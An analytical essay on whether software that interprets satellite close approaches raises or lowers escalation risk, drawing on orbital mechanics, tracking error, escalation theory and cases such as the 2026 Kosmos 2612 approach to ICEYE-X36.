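# Automated interpretation of ambiguous satellite maneuvers and the risk of escalation

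## Satellite approaches, warning systems and how crises escalate

Automated interpretation of satellite maneuvers uses software to detect when a satellite has changed its orbit, identify the satellite, and estimate whether the change is a threat. Demand for it exists because Chinese, Russian and American satellites now regularly make close approaches to other countries' satellites without coordinating with the operators, a pattern described in *RPO Activities*, a Secure World Foundation paper (Samson, 2026).

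A satellite that approaches another may only be taking photographs, or it may be moving into position for an attack, and observers on the ground may see the same track in both cases. A government that guesses wrong can lose a satellite it might have protected, or respond to a harmless approach with a hostile act. It is an open question whether software that interprets these maneuvers makes such a crisis more or less likely to escalate, and answering it takes some knowledge of orbits, tracking and how conflicts escalate.

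### Orbits and the cost of an approach

The two regions of space that matter most here are low Earth orbit and geostationary orbit. Satellites in low Earth orbit fly about 160 to 2,000 km up, travel at 7 to 8 km per second and circle the planet in 1.5 to 2 hours. A geostationary satellite orbits 35,786 km above the equator at 3 km per second. It takes 24 hours to go around, so it stays above one spot on the turning Earth, which suits television and communications.

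Satellites in lower orbits move faster, so an operator who accelerates a satellite to catch another will lift it into a higher, slower orbit, where it falls behind. To catch up, the operator has to brake, drop to a lower orbit, gain ground there, and then fire the engine again to climb back. Reesman and Wilson (2020), in a primer for The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government, call this a phasing maneuver. To stay near its target, a satellite must match the target's altitude, its position along the orbit, and its orbital plane, the tilted disc that the orbit traces around the Earth. Rendezvous and proximity operations (RPO) are maneuvers that bring one spacecraft close to another and keep it there or dock it.

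Every step requires delta-v, the change in velocity, in meters per second, that a maneuver needs or that a satellite's fuel allows. For a satellite moving at speed v in a near-circular orbit of radius a, turning the orbital plane by an angle θ takes 2v·sin(θ/2), while changing the radius by a small amount Δa takes about v·Δa/2a. At an altitude of 540 km, a one-degree turn therefore takes roughly 130 m/s, and a 50 km climb takes only about 27 m/s. *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612* (Buitrago Montenegro, 2026), a reconstruction of a Russian military satellite's October 2026 approach to the commercial radar satellite ICEYE-X36, gives 117 m/s for a single plane match of less than one degree. Shoebox-sized satellites have less delta-v than that for their whole lives, if they carry propellant at all. An operator can save some fuel by waiting for two orbital planes to drift together, because the Earth's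 bulge slowly rotates the planes at rates that depend on altitude and tilt.

Approaches are slow. Reesman and Wilson calculate that a satellite 500 km up needs at least four hours to reach another on the far side of the same orbit by dropping back. Moving ahead takes about 18 hours, because the satellite has to brake and a harder burn would send it into the atmosphere. In geostationary orbit, most commercial operators use a few meters per second of velocity change to reposition a satellite, and the move takes up to several weeks. An attacker moving faster would be conspicuous. But once a satellite has matched its target's orbital plane and timing, its operator can choose when to close the remaining distance and can do so quickly.

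### What the tracking data show

Radars and telescopes detect a satellite only while it is in view. They send each detection to a cataloging agency, usually a military organization or a company, which combines it with earlier detections to estimate the orbit. The agency publishes the estimate as a two-line element set (TLE), a short record of the orbit at one moment that anyone can use to predict the satellite's later positions.

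Buitrago Montenegro measured the accuracy of those predictions for two satellites by comparing old predictions with newer element sets. New sets typically appeared every 6.4 hours for one satellite and every 8 hours for the other. A prediction one day ahead was nearly always right to within about 1 km. At five days the error could reach 16 km for one of the satellites, and at seven days 32 km. Element sets come without an uncertainty estimate, so users have to make their own.

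Operators of military satellites seldom announce their maneuvers, so analysts infer them from jumps between successive orbital element sets. Several engine firings between two sets look like one. Some satellites never appear in the public catalog, for national security reasons. A five-day forecast with an error of 16 km is too imprecise to show whether a satellite will pass its neighbor at 5 km or at 20 km.

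### One approach, many purposes

Better tracking would show more precisely where a satellite is going, but not why. Samson lists what a satellite might do once it gets close to another: inspect it, listen to what it receives or transmits, jam it, interfere with its optical sensors, release an object slowly or at speed, grab it, or just test whether the approach is possible. An inspector satellite, which approaches others to photograph them or listen to them, flies much the same route as a repair craft or a weapon.

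A satellite's hardware is not much better evidence of intent than its movements. A robotic arm can refuel a satellite or tow away a dead one, and Scott Theiring of The Aerospace Corporation told Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, that the skills for such work overlap with those for "more nefarious purposes." Buitrago Montenegro points out that an approach made with the permission of the target's owner would produce the same orbital signature as one made without it.

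Distance is a poor test of hostility. Reesman and Wilson describe an operator who matches planes with a target but passes it at 100 km instead of 10, so that the pass looks like a coincidence. From there, only a small burn would put the satellite on a collision course. Samson therefore argues that the delta-v needed to complete an approach is often a better measure of the threat than distance. Operators also differ in how close an approach they tolerate. Reesman and Wilson suggest that the operator of a geostationary satellite may be satisfied with 50 km of separation, while the operator of a crewed station may allow nothing within 150 km.

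Evading every approaching spacecraft is a poor policy, because each maneuver burns fuel that the satellite cannot easily replace and often interrupts its work, which may be all that an attacker wanted. Ignoring approaches has also become harder to justify. In September 2026, US Space Command held its first exercise with spacecraft maneuvering in orbit under simulated contested conditions (Tingley, 2026, *US military practices orbital dogfighting in 1st-ever 'live fly' exercise in space*). The same month, US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced on-orbit space control weapons in a speech (U.S. Space Force, 2026, *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons*).

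### From observation to response

The process that leads from a satellite maneuver to a government's response has five steps: detecting the maneuver, identifying the object, judging its purpose, issuing an alert and responding. The first three make up most of what militaries call space domain awareness, which means tracking objects in orbit and working out what they are, what they can do and why they move. Software is now used at every step, though its role is much better established in the early steps than in the later ones.

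Computers are well suited to detecting satellite maneuvers. A program compares each new element set with the position the old one predicted, or with the satellite's usual behavior, called its pattern of life. Ashton Harvey of the National Reconnaissance Office, the US agency that runs spy satellites, said in Breaking Defense's *To kill the kill chains* that algorithms are good at searching streams of data and flagging what is "not nominal."

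Identification means matching a track to a known object, which is hardest just after a launch. The Space Force's SDA TAP Lab is an accelerator where companies build tracking software in short projects. Space Systems Command reported one case in which trackers lost newly launched payloads and companies working with the lab found them a few hours later. The team produced an element set, the numbers that describe an orbit, almost a day sooner than the standard public process, partly by automating steps.

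Measurements alone do not show why a satellite maneuvered, but some programs estimate its purpose with an intent score, a number for how hostile the maneuver appears. *PairWatch* (2026) describes one that takes two weeks of public orbital data on two satellites and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that one is making an "adversarial" approach to the other. The paper's definition of "adversarial" includes lingering near another country's satellite to gather signals or make a political point. A score near 1 would therefore not distinguish an eavesdropper from an attacker, and a commander who saw only the number might not know that.

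Companies in the TAP Lab have built Welder's Arc, which Space Systems Command calls a prototype threat-warning system. It combines commercial modules from many vendors.

Ambitions for automation exceed current practice most at the response stage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops* describes R2C2, a control system for satellites that must move often, including to dodge threats. In *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)* (2025), a call for research, MIT Lincoln Laboratory asks for threat analysis on board the satellite, "orchestrated response," and methods that cut delay in the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, by at least half. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explores software agents that would manage close encounters between satellites on their own, and recommends that policymakers set boundaries for such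 autonomy.

An error early in the chain affects the later steps. If the software ties a track to the wrong satellite, it will compare the maneuver with the wrong pattern of life, and normal behavior may look strange. It is also tempting to treat the whole chain as detection. Sean Allen, who heads the TAP Lab, told Breaking Defense that engineers took readily to the instruction to "detect the start of a kill chain" because they could measure event detection. They can measure whether an engine fired, but they would need to know somebody's plans to tell whether the firing began a kill chain.

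Missile warning follows the same five steps in far less time. A satellite detects the heat of a launch, and crews work out what was launched and where it is heading, then alert the people who must decide what to do. The United States is replacing the equipment for this and has retired the last two satellites of a system that dates from the 1970s (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Lockheed Martin's *Space-based Threat Detection Security is Getting Smarter* describes the newer design, in which one layer of satellites tracks missiles and another relays the data. A missile fired from the ground can reach a satellite in low orbit in under ten minutes, by Reesman and Wilson's figures, while an orbital approach takes days or weeks. Missile-warning crews must often determine whether an event happened at all, whereas a satellite approach is usually real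 and the doubt is about what it means.

### Kinds of escalation

A misjudged warning can cause a conflict to escalate. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the research organization RAND, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one participant considers significant. These lines are subjective, and opponents may not know where each other's lie. In 1995, NATO planners in Bosnia chose cruise missiles for an attack on an air-defense target purely because they suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw the choice as a major escalation. The lines were especially vague for space at the time of the study, when American analysts could not predict with certainty how their own government would react if someone destroyed its satellites.

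Escalation is deliberate when a government crosses a line more or less knowingly and expects to gain by it, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. It is inadvertent when a government acts intentionally but does not realize that the act crosses a line for the other side. For example, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea in 1950 after their leaders had dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, and China then entered the war. Escalation is accidental when it starts with an event that nobody in charge intended. On August 24, 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

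An inspection flight that alarms the target's owner is an example of inadvertent escalation. If the owner then jams the inspecting satellite because a warning system wrongly reported an attack, the jamming is deliberate, but the RAND study notes that such a case resembles accidental escalation in some ways. These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Threats may deter a government that is weighing deliberate escalation, but they are useless against one that does not realize it is near a line and needs information instead. Steps taken to deter an enemy may also make accidents more likely.

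In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen argued that a conventional war in Europe could damage Soviet early warning and missile submarines so badly that Moscow would fear a nuclear first strike and consider using its own weapons before losing them. A foreign satellite approaching a missile-warning satellite might cause a similar fear.

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorization, though it accepts that provocative incidents can make a crisis worse. On that view, a leader ordering a response based on a misread maneuver is a greater concern than a war starting without anyone's orders.

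### Two hypotheses

Supporters of automated interpretation expect it to lower the risk of escalation, partly by making surprise less likely. General Chance Saltzman, as head of the Space Force, said in 2024 that the country could not afford to miscalculate the "intentions of our potential adversaries" and needed timely warning. Marquay Edmondson, a Space Force officer, quotes the remark in Stanford Law School's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Empower Intelligence Analysis in the Space Domain* and adds that the volume of sensor data now overwhelms analysts. Software can check every satellite in the catalog and apply one standard to all of them, while people bring preconceptions. Harvey told Breaking Defense that operators usually dismiss a program's non-intuitive findings as mistakes, but that in many cases the program had found something they had never imagined. Supporters also expect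 automation to provide earlier warning. Shannon Pallone, a Space Force acquisition official, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that speed matters because it reduces uncertainty for decision-makers. Samson is not arguing for automation, but gives the hypothesis some support by noting that good tracking can verify what happened in orbit and limit how escalatory it seems.

The opposing hypothesis is that automated interpretation raises the risk of escalation. *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (2026) notes that an observer of a close approach cannot easily tell whether it is benign or calls for a response. A label such as "hostile," or a score of 0.9, adds no knowledge of the other side's plans, but it looks like an established fact. Samson asks how anyone can determine what is anomalous when countries have not agreed on what is normal, and a program that flags anomalies has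 to use somebody's definition. Those who hold this view also expect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But Pat Biltgen, who works on military AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Breaking Defense that operators who see one obvious error tend to write off the whole system.

Both camps agree that automation speeds up interpretation. In *Space Force opens secretive space tracking to commercial firms*, a press article reposted by the campaign group Global Network Against Weapons and Nuclear Power in Space, Allen looks forward to predicting intent 10 or 100 times faster, with tools that begin to recommend actions and so shorten the time for decisions. Supporters see this speed as a gain in time, because if an alert comes two days sooner and the deadline for acting doesn't change, officials have two more days to collect data or telephone the other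 government. But if commanders use the faster alert to respond faster, in line with the research call's target for the kill chain, they have less time to reconsider.

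## Recorded satellite approaches and how governments read them

For more than ten years, Russia, the United States and China have flown satellites close to other countries' spacecraft or practiced flying their own close together. No publicly known approach has ended in an attack. Governments have still called many of their rivals' approaches spying, threats or weapons tests, while they tend to describe their own as inspection.

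### Visitors in geostationary orbit

Russia launched the first of its Luch satellites, also known as Olymp-K, in September 2014. The next year the satellite parked for about five months between two commercial communications satellites, Intelsat 7 and Intelsat 901, and at times came within roughly 10 km of them. Intelsat complained publicly that Russia had not answered its questions. In 2017 the same satellite approached Athena-Fidus, which carries French and Italian military communications. Florence Parly, then France's defense minister, disclosed the approach in September 2018 and called it espionage. Within a year France announced plans for guard satellites and for lasers to dazzle intruders. According to Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026), news outlets reported in February 2026 that Luch satellites were pursuing Intelsat and Eutelsat satellites.

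Parly's reading is plausible. A satellite parked beside a communications satellite sits inside the beam that ground stations aim at its neighbor, so it can record what they send. Eavesdropping would also explain the long stays. But the same position would suit a jammer, and outside observers cannot rule out that purpose just because the satellite has never transmitted.

The United States also operates inspection satellites in the same region, under the Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program (GSSAP). The Air Force revealed the program in 2014 and launched the first two satellites that July. General William Shelton, who then ran Air Force Space Command, called the satellites a "neighborhood watch." In early 2022 a GSSAP satellite, USA 270, closed in on two newly launched Chinese satellites, Shiyan-12-01 and Shiyan-12-02. Private trackers saw the Chinese satellites move off in opposite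 directions, and one took up a position from which it could observe USA 270 in good light. Nothing further came of the encounter.

China's best-known close approaches in geostationary orbit involved its own satellites. It launched Shijian-21 (SJ-21) in October 2021, saying that the satellite would test ways of reducing space debris. In January 2022 SJ-21 attached itself to a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it to an orbit reaching about 3,000 km above the geostationary belt. This matched China's stated purpose, but a satellite with that ability could also tow away a working satellite. General James Dickinson, then head of US Space Command, had warned Congress in 2021 that the robotic arm on an earlier Chinese satellite could lead to a system for grappling other countries' spacecraft.

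In January 2025, China launched SJ-25 to test refueling. That summer, private trackers watched SJ-25 and SJ-21 come so close that telescopes could no longer tell them apart, which suggested they had docked. Two GSSAP satellites moved into position to watch. Anyone who knew only the tracks would have seen two American military satellites closing in on a Chinese pair during a delicate operation.

### Inspectors in low Earth orbit

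Russia has also flown a series of small inspector satellites in low orbit, often releasing one from another. According to The Space Review, Kosmos 2504 was launched in 2015 as an undeclared companion to three communications satellites, sat idle, and in March 2017 passed within two kilometers of a piece of debris from a Chinese anti-satellite test. Kosmos 2519 followed in June 2017 and released Kosmos 2521, which released Kosmos 2523. Russian officials said Kosmos 2521 was meant to inspect a Russian satellite. Yleem Poblete, a US assistant secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in 2018 that Kosmos 2521's behavior was abnormal for an inspector, but conceded that the United States was not certain what it was and could not verify it.

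The best-known of these missions involved an American spy satellite. Russia launched Kosmos 2542 in November 2019, and in December it released a smaller satellite, Kosmos 2543. Russia's defense ministry said the smaller craft would assess the condition of Russian satellites. But in January 2020, Kosmos 2542 adjusted its orbit to keep pace with USA-245, an American imaging satellite. General John Raymond, then head of the Space Force, said the Russian satellites had come within about 100 miles (160 km) of the American one. He called this "unusual and disturbing" and said the United States had raised the matter with Moscow.

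At 160 km neither satellite was in danger of a collision. The Americans had a better reason for concern later that year. In July 2020 Kosmos 2543 released an object at up to 186 meters per second, and US Space Command called this a weapons test, according to America 2.0's *Space War Watch* (2026), an online tracker of the risk of an attack in orbit. Russia denied that it was one. The speed is evidence against an ordinary inspection, since an inspector needs to match its target's motion. Still, the object flew near another Russian satellite and hit nothing.

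In 2024 commercial sensors recorded five Chinese satellites maneuvering around one another in low orbit. They were three Shiyan-24C experimental satellites and Shijian-605 A and B, a type analysts associate with signals intelligence. In March 2025 General Michael Guetlein, then the Space Force's second-ranking officer, described the event as "dogfighting in space" and said that China was practicing tactics for operations "from one satellite to another" (Albon, 2025, *China demonstrated 'satellite dogfighting,' Space Force general says*). The maneuvers did not target any other country's satellites. They showed that Chinese controllers can coordinate several craft at close range, an ability useful for inspection and servicing as well as for the combat that "dogfighting" implies.

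### Kosmos 2612 and ICEYE-X36

The approach of October 2026 is the most closely watched on record. ICEYE is a Finnish company with more than 70 radar satellites, which can image the ground at night and through cloud. It sells images to customers including Ukraine's defense ministry. ICEYE-X36, registered in the United States, weighs about 90 kg. In 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told the United Nations that such "quasi-civilian infrastructure" might become a legitimate target for retaliation. Supercluster, a space news site, quotes this warning in its account of the first approaches.

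In April, Russia launched six military satellites, Kosmos 2609 to 2614, on a single rocket. In late May, several of them used a good deal of fuel to match the orbital plane of ICEYE-X36. Accounts differ on how many satellites were involved and how close they came. America 2.0, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that there were five and that Kosmos 2609 passed 2.5 km from ICEYE-X36 on May 26. *Checkmate?*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, counts four. COMSPOC, a tracking company, told Supercluster that Kosmos 2614 came no closer than 43 km on May 29. Bart Hendrickx, an independent researcher of the Russian space program, told Meduza that satellites in earlier encounters had stayed at least several dozen kilometers apart.

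RUSI considered three motives in June. It thought intimidation alone was unlikely, because Russia would not waste the fuel of four new satellites on a political gesture. It judged that Russia most likely wanted to intercept or jam ICEYE's data, and that physical destruction was possible but unlikely. ICEYE-X36 did not appear to have moved out of the way. Two experienced observers, Marco Langbroek, who runs a satellite tracking station in the Netherlands, and the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, doubted that the satellite was a target. Langbroek thought the matching orbital planes might be a coincidence, and McDowell was skeptical of the May approaches.

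Langbroek changed his mind in the fall. *KOSMOS 2612 and ICEYE-X36* (2026), a post on the blog of his station, SatTrackCam Leiden, lists maneuvers by Kosmos 2612 on September 30 and October 12, 15 and 16, which brought its altitude, orbital period and orbital shape into line with ICEYE-X36's. Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) puts the burns on September 29, October 11 and October 13 to 15. A difference of a day is normal when analysts infer burns from gaps between element sets. In both accounts the satellite made a series of corrections toward the same target, which is hard to explain as coincidence.

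After the October 12 burn, Kosmos 2612 was about 475 km behind ICEYE-X36 and gaining slowly. On October 16 it passed a few kilometers from ICEYE-X36, which McDowell confirmed. On the evening of October 17, Langbroek calculated a separation of 1 to 2 km, predicted that it might shrink to a few meters overnight, and wondered whether he was watching the first attack by one satellite on another. He added that if ICEYE-X36 went silent that night, it would be suspicious but hard to attribute to Kosmos 2612.

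No attack was publicly reported. According to Meduza, Langbroek later estimated that the closest approach occurred at 1:35 a.m. GMT on October 18, at a distance of between 26 and 470 meters. Kosmos 2612 had moved away by October 27. Space Scout knew of no reported malfunction but could not establish whether ICEYE-X36 was working normally. Hendrickx knew of no earlier encounter at such close range in low Earth orbit. Space Scout calls it the first close rendezvous with any unwilling target, but that overlooks earlier approaches in geostationary orbit.

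### How close it came

Published distances for the encounter vary by a factor of about forty. A photograph by the satellite imaging company Vantor shows the two craft just over 1 km apart, though they may have come closer at another time. Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* gives less than 1 km. Orbital Radar's *COSMOS 2612 ⟷ ICEYE-X36* (2026) announces a pass at 26 meters. This matches the bottom of Langbroek's range, but Orbital Radar puts the pass at 16:07 GMT on October 19, more than 38 hours later.

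Orbital Radar calculated its figure by projecting both satellites forward from their latest public element sets and finding when their predicted positions were closest. The site warns that these data have kilometer-scale uncertainty, so a calculated gap of 26 meters means that the satellites were probably within a kilometer or two of each other. The same page lists 136 meters, 578 meters and 7.82 km for the pair, and its title uses the smallest figure. Choosing the lowest of several uncertain estimates makes an approach look closer than it was.

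An alarm based on such distances would perform badly. Suppose that the estimated positions of two satellites along their orbits have independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 km. The error in the gap between them then has a standard deviation of √2 km, or about 1.4 km. An alarm that sounds whenever the calculated gap is below 1 km would miss 48% of approaches to a true distance of 200 meters. It would also sound for 8% of satellites that were actually 3 km away. If the software repeated the calculation with five independent sets of data, about a third of those satellites would set off the alarm at least once. Lowering the threshold to 100 meters would reduce these false alarms, but the alarm would miss about 94% of the 200-meter approaches.

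An alarm that waited for the final kilometer might also sound too late, after the encounter was over. America 2.0 estimated that the two satellites were moving at a few meters per second relative to each other. At 3 meters per second, a satellite covers a kilometer in under six minutes, while new public element sets for such satellites typically arrive hours apart.

The governments of larger countries do not depend on public data. An operator usually knows its own satellite's position to within meters, and militaries can point radars and telescopes at any pair of satellites they want to watch. General Douglas Schiess, who now heads the Space Force, said that the US military had tracked the encounter throughout. But journalists, insurers, smaller countries and most outside analysts work from the public catalog, and a figure like 26 meters can influence public debate during a crisis before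 anyone corrects it.

America 2.0 tried a test that was much less sensitive to kilometer-scale errors in distance. On October 17 it calculated that Kosmos 2612 would drift at least 15 km behind ICEYE-X36 by October 24 if it did not fire its engine. If it was still within a few kilometers on that date, its controllers must have fired the engine to keep it there. The trackers stated this test before they knew the result. The test could show that the shadowing was deliberate, but not its purpose.

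### What Washington and Moscow said

The warnings began before the closest approach, when CSIS published *Could Russia Be Poised to Use an On-Orbit Weapon* (Li, 2026) on October 15. The analysis noted Russia's history of weapons tests in orbit and argued that Moscow might be betting on a weak Western response to an attack. CSIS acknowledged that no public information showed Russia releasing an object near a satellite other than its own. It urged the United States and Europe to decide and make clear how they would respond to a hostile act in space.

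On October 21 the United States accused Russia at the United Nations of deliberately moving a military satellite with an undisclosed mission "dangerously" close to a US-registered one (Livingstone, 2026, *'The West can't stop me'*). American officials called the move "deliberately reckless" (Eckel, *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby*). Their charges went beyond the risk of a collision to include "threatening behavior" and orbital "weapons operations" (Wilkins, 2026, *US Government Accuses Russian Spacecraft of "Threatening Behavior" and Orbital "Weapons Operations"*).

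Russia answered the same day in general terms. Its foreign ministry dismissed Western claims about Russian space activity as absurd and part of a propaganda campaign, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД назвал абсурдными домыслы Запада о космической деятельности России* (2026). Vorontsov, the official who had made the 2022 threat, told the UN committee on disarmament that NATO countries were using supposedly civilian satellites to support combat operations, and that this amounted to indirect participation in a war. Sputnik's *俄外交部：北约将民用航天系统用于战斗行动* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency, includes the accusation but does not explain what Kosmos 2612 was doing. Russia also proposed that states legally commit not to place weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026).

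Two days earlier, the military commentator Yuri Knutov had defended the approach more fully in *Орбитальный контроль* (2026), published in the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta. He argued that it was a lawful inspection. He wrote that states must register their satellites with the UN and declare their purpose, but that military satellites are often presented as civilian ones, so Russia had reason to look. This is a commentator's view, not official policy, and RUSI had already objected in June that a close look would reveal little because ICEYE publishes its satellites' capabilities. Knutov's appeal to registration was also weakened in December, when Russia stopped notifying the UN about its own military satellites, according to *росія більше не повідомлятиме ООН про свої військові супутники*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

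Schiess offered a calmer reading on November 4, two weeks after the American complaint. He cited the encounter as an example of potential adversaries using space "to message to others that 'hey, we have a capability'" (Harper, 2026, *Space Force chief*). Others had reached similar conclusions. Wall (2026), in *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft*, quotes the view that Russia was showing off its military prowess in a way that Ukraine could not answer. Space Scout thought Russia probably wanted to show that it could deliver a weapon, and perhaps to frighten companies considering helping Ukraine.

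These readings fit later events better than the fear of an imminent attack did, since Kosmos 2612 came close and left without any reported damage. They are consistent with the American complaint, because a display of the ability to attack is both a message and a threat. They weaken RUSI's argument about fuel use, because if Russia meant to send a message, using that fuel may have helped make it convincing. Jamming or eavesdropping remains possible, because only ICEYE and its customers would know of lost data, and the company declined to comment on the approaches in May.

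### American weapons in orbit

The United States had announced its weapons in orbit a month before the encounter. General Schiess later said that the announcement was deliberate and had been approved at the level of the secretary of war. He said it was meant to deter opponents, who must know about a capability before they can fear it. He also said the weapons are there to defend American forces against attacks that rely on space systems. When Harper asked about their type and number, Schiess would not discuss them.

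The disclosure probably makes American approaches look more dangerous, and the secrecy about details adds to the effect. Before September, a Chinese officer who watched a GSSAP satellite close in could at least consider the American description of it as a surveillance craft. The officer now knows that some American satellites carry weapons but not which ones, and to be cautious must treat any unfamiliar American satellite that approaches as possibly armed. Russian and Chinese planners may well have assumed this already, and if so, their private judgments will change little. But they can now cite an American admission to justify a response publicly. Vorontsov told the UN in October that the appearance of weapons in space had sharply raised the chance of armed conflict in orbit.

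The US held an exercise that same month, which Space Command called Apollo Maneuvers. Tingley quotes the claim that the side able to maneuver persistently and at scale will "set the operational rhythm in orbit." Eighteen months earlier, General Guetlein had presented similar practice by China as a worrying sign, and Chinese officers could fairly describe Apollo Maneuvers in the same words.

### How many approaches, and how many attacks

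No government publishes a count of unrequested approaches, so any total is an estimate. The named cases come to about 17 if each pairing of an approaching satellite with a foreign target counts once and the May and October approaches to ICEYE-X36 count separately. Five involve Luch satellites, two the Russian satellites near USA-245, four the GSSAP satellites near Chinese craft, and six the Kosmos satellites near ICEYE-X36. This count excludes maneuvers among one country's own satellites and the pass by a piece of debris. The Luch and GSSAP satellites have made many more approaches than the well-known ones, so a reasonable guess for the public total is around 50, though the true figure could be half or double that.

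None of the 50 approaches is known to have ended in an attack. RUSI notes that countries have tested destructive weapons only on their own satellites. If the approaches were independent and alike, zero attacks in 50 would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 6% per approach. They are neither, since a few programs account for most of them and nearly all took place outside a direct war between the countries involved. Even ICEYE-X36, which serves a country at war with Russia, belongs to a company from a third country. A peacetime rate is therefore weak evidence of what the same maneuver would mean just before a war over Taiwan.

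The answer also depends on what counts as hostile. Parly called the visit to Athena-Fidus espionage, and if eavesdropping counts, a large share of the Luch visits were probably hostile. Most of these cases would then be positive examples for training an intent score, whereas none would be if eavesdropping were excluded.

Secrecy also limits the record. The US military omits the orbits of its classified satellites from the public catalog, so American approaches are harder for outsiders to see than Russian or Chinese ones, and the published list probably undercounts American approaches. Owners may also not disclose interference, to avoid revealing a weakness. Langbroek's concern about attribution applies to past cases too, because a failure that followed an approach may have been recorded as an ordinary malfunction.

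An approach that ends peacefully may still have had a hostile purpose. Kosmos 2612's controllers now know how much fuel and time it takes to reach an ICEYE satellite, and whether its owner will move it. If Russia attacks one in a later crisis, the October approach will have served as a rehearsal, but any database that labels approaches by their outcomes would list it as harmless today.

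## What a maneuver can reveal about intent

Since the Cold War, political scientists have studied how one government can infer another's plans from its actions. One basic result is that an action, whether a troop movement or a satellite maneuver, is evidence of hostility only to the extent that hostile governments take it more often than peaceful ones. Close approaches to other satellites don't by themselves prove hostility, because peaceful governments make them too.

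### How much one approach proves

Suppose 10,000 operators could fly a satellite up to a certain target, and 100 of them (1%) are hostile. If 90% of the hostile operators and 30% of the peaceful ones approach, there will be 90 hostile approaches and 2,970 peaceful ones, so an approach raises the probability of hostility from 1% to only about 3%. If just 1% of the peaceful operators approach, there will be 90 hostile approaches and 99 peaceful ones, so an approach raises the probability to about 48%.

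Under Bayes' rule, the odds that an operator is hostile after an approach equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the share of hostile operators who approach divided by the share of peaceful operators who do. If 90% of hostile operators approach, the ratio is 3 when 30% of peaceful operators also approach and 90 when only 1% do.

Better sensors barely change the result. In the case with a ratio of 3, a report from a tracking network that detects 80% of approaches and has a 5% false-alarm rate raises the probability of hostility to 2.6%. A report from a perfect network would raise it to 2.9%. Better tracking could not raise it further, because the remaining doubt comes from how operators behave.

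*Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* notes that peaceful approaches are also becoming more common, because companies and governments now fly missions to service, inspect and remove satellites. In February 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies to build inspection satellites for geostationary orbit under its GHOST-R program. According to The Space Review's *The ghost in the orbit* (2026), the companies would operate the satellites before handing them to the government within 36 months. As such missions become more common, the likelihood ratio falls and each approach becomes weaker evidence of hostility.

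Clinton Clark of ExoAnalytic Solutions, which runs a large commercial telescope network, is more hopeful about sensors. In a 2026 Via Satellite article, Clark argued that establishing who did something in orbit, and why, is mostly "a tempo problem" that faster and more persistent tracking can solve. Clark's best example is the breakup of the communications satellite Intelsat 33E in October 2024. Days of observation from several sites confirmed that no adversary was involved, which could matter a great deal in a crisis. But that example concerns what happened rather than why. One of Russia's Luch satellites came within 2 km of an Intelsat satellite in August 2024. The Luch satellites have been tracked for a decade, yet Clark's own list of their possible purposes still ranges from surveillance to preparation for an attack.

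Persistent tracking can reveal intent if it picks up several independent signs. Four independent signs, each three times as common among hostile operators as among others, would together raise the probability of hostile intent from 1% to 45%. However, many of the signs are not independent. Any operator who wants to meet another satellite has to match its orbital plane, altitude and timing, so a program that counts these as three independent pieces of evidence will greatly overestimate the probability of hostile intent.

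### Signals, indices and costs

Some acts distinguish hostile governments from peaceful ones. The political scientist Robert Jervis separated signals from indices in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. A signal is a message that an actor can send easily, whether or not it is true. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains that an index is behavior that is hard to fake because it demands too much of the actor or is too closely tied to what the actor really is. Russia's statement that Kosmos 2543 would inspect Russian satellites was a signal, while the fast-moving object that the satellite later released was closer to an index.

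Governments constantly look for indices. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observes that they pay special attention to acts they think a state content with the status quo would not take. In January 1939, Mussolini told British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack, and asked what the additional arms were for. Chamberlain's implied inference was sound, but Jervis warns that many like it are wrong because states underestimate how threatening they look to others.

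The fuel used in a maneuver helps reveal its purpose only if some purposes would justify using that much and others would not. Suppose an approach is worth 20 units to an attacker and 10 to an eavesdropper. If the fuel is worth 5 units, both will make the approach. The approach distinguishes them only if the fuel is worth between 10 and 20 units, because then only the attacker will make it. The fuel Russia used to reach ICEYE-X36 therefore shows that Moscow valued being there, but Russia might have used that much to spy, to attack or to send a warning.

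Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, analyzes two ways leaders can make a threat credible. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilize troops, or they can tie their own hands with a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though Fearon admits that real cases do not always follow this logic. Slantchev objects that military moves do both at once. This applies well to satellites, because an approach burns fuel that the operator cannot recover and also puts the satellite where an attack would be easier. Even an approach meant only as a message therefore increases the danger to its target.

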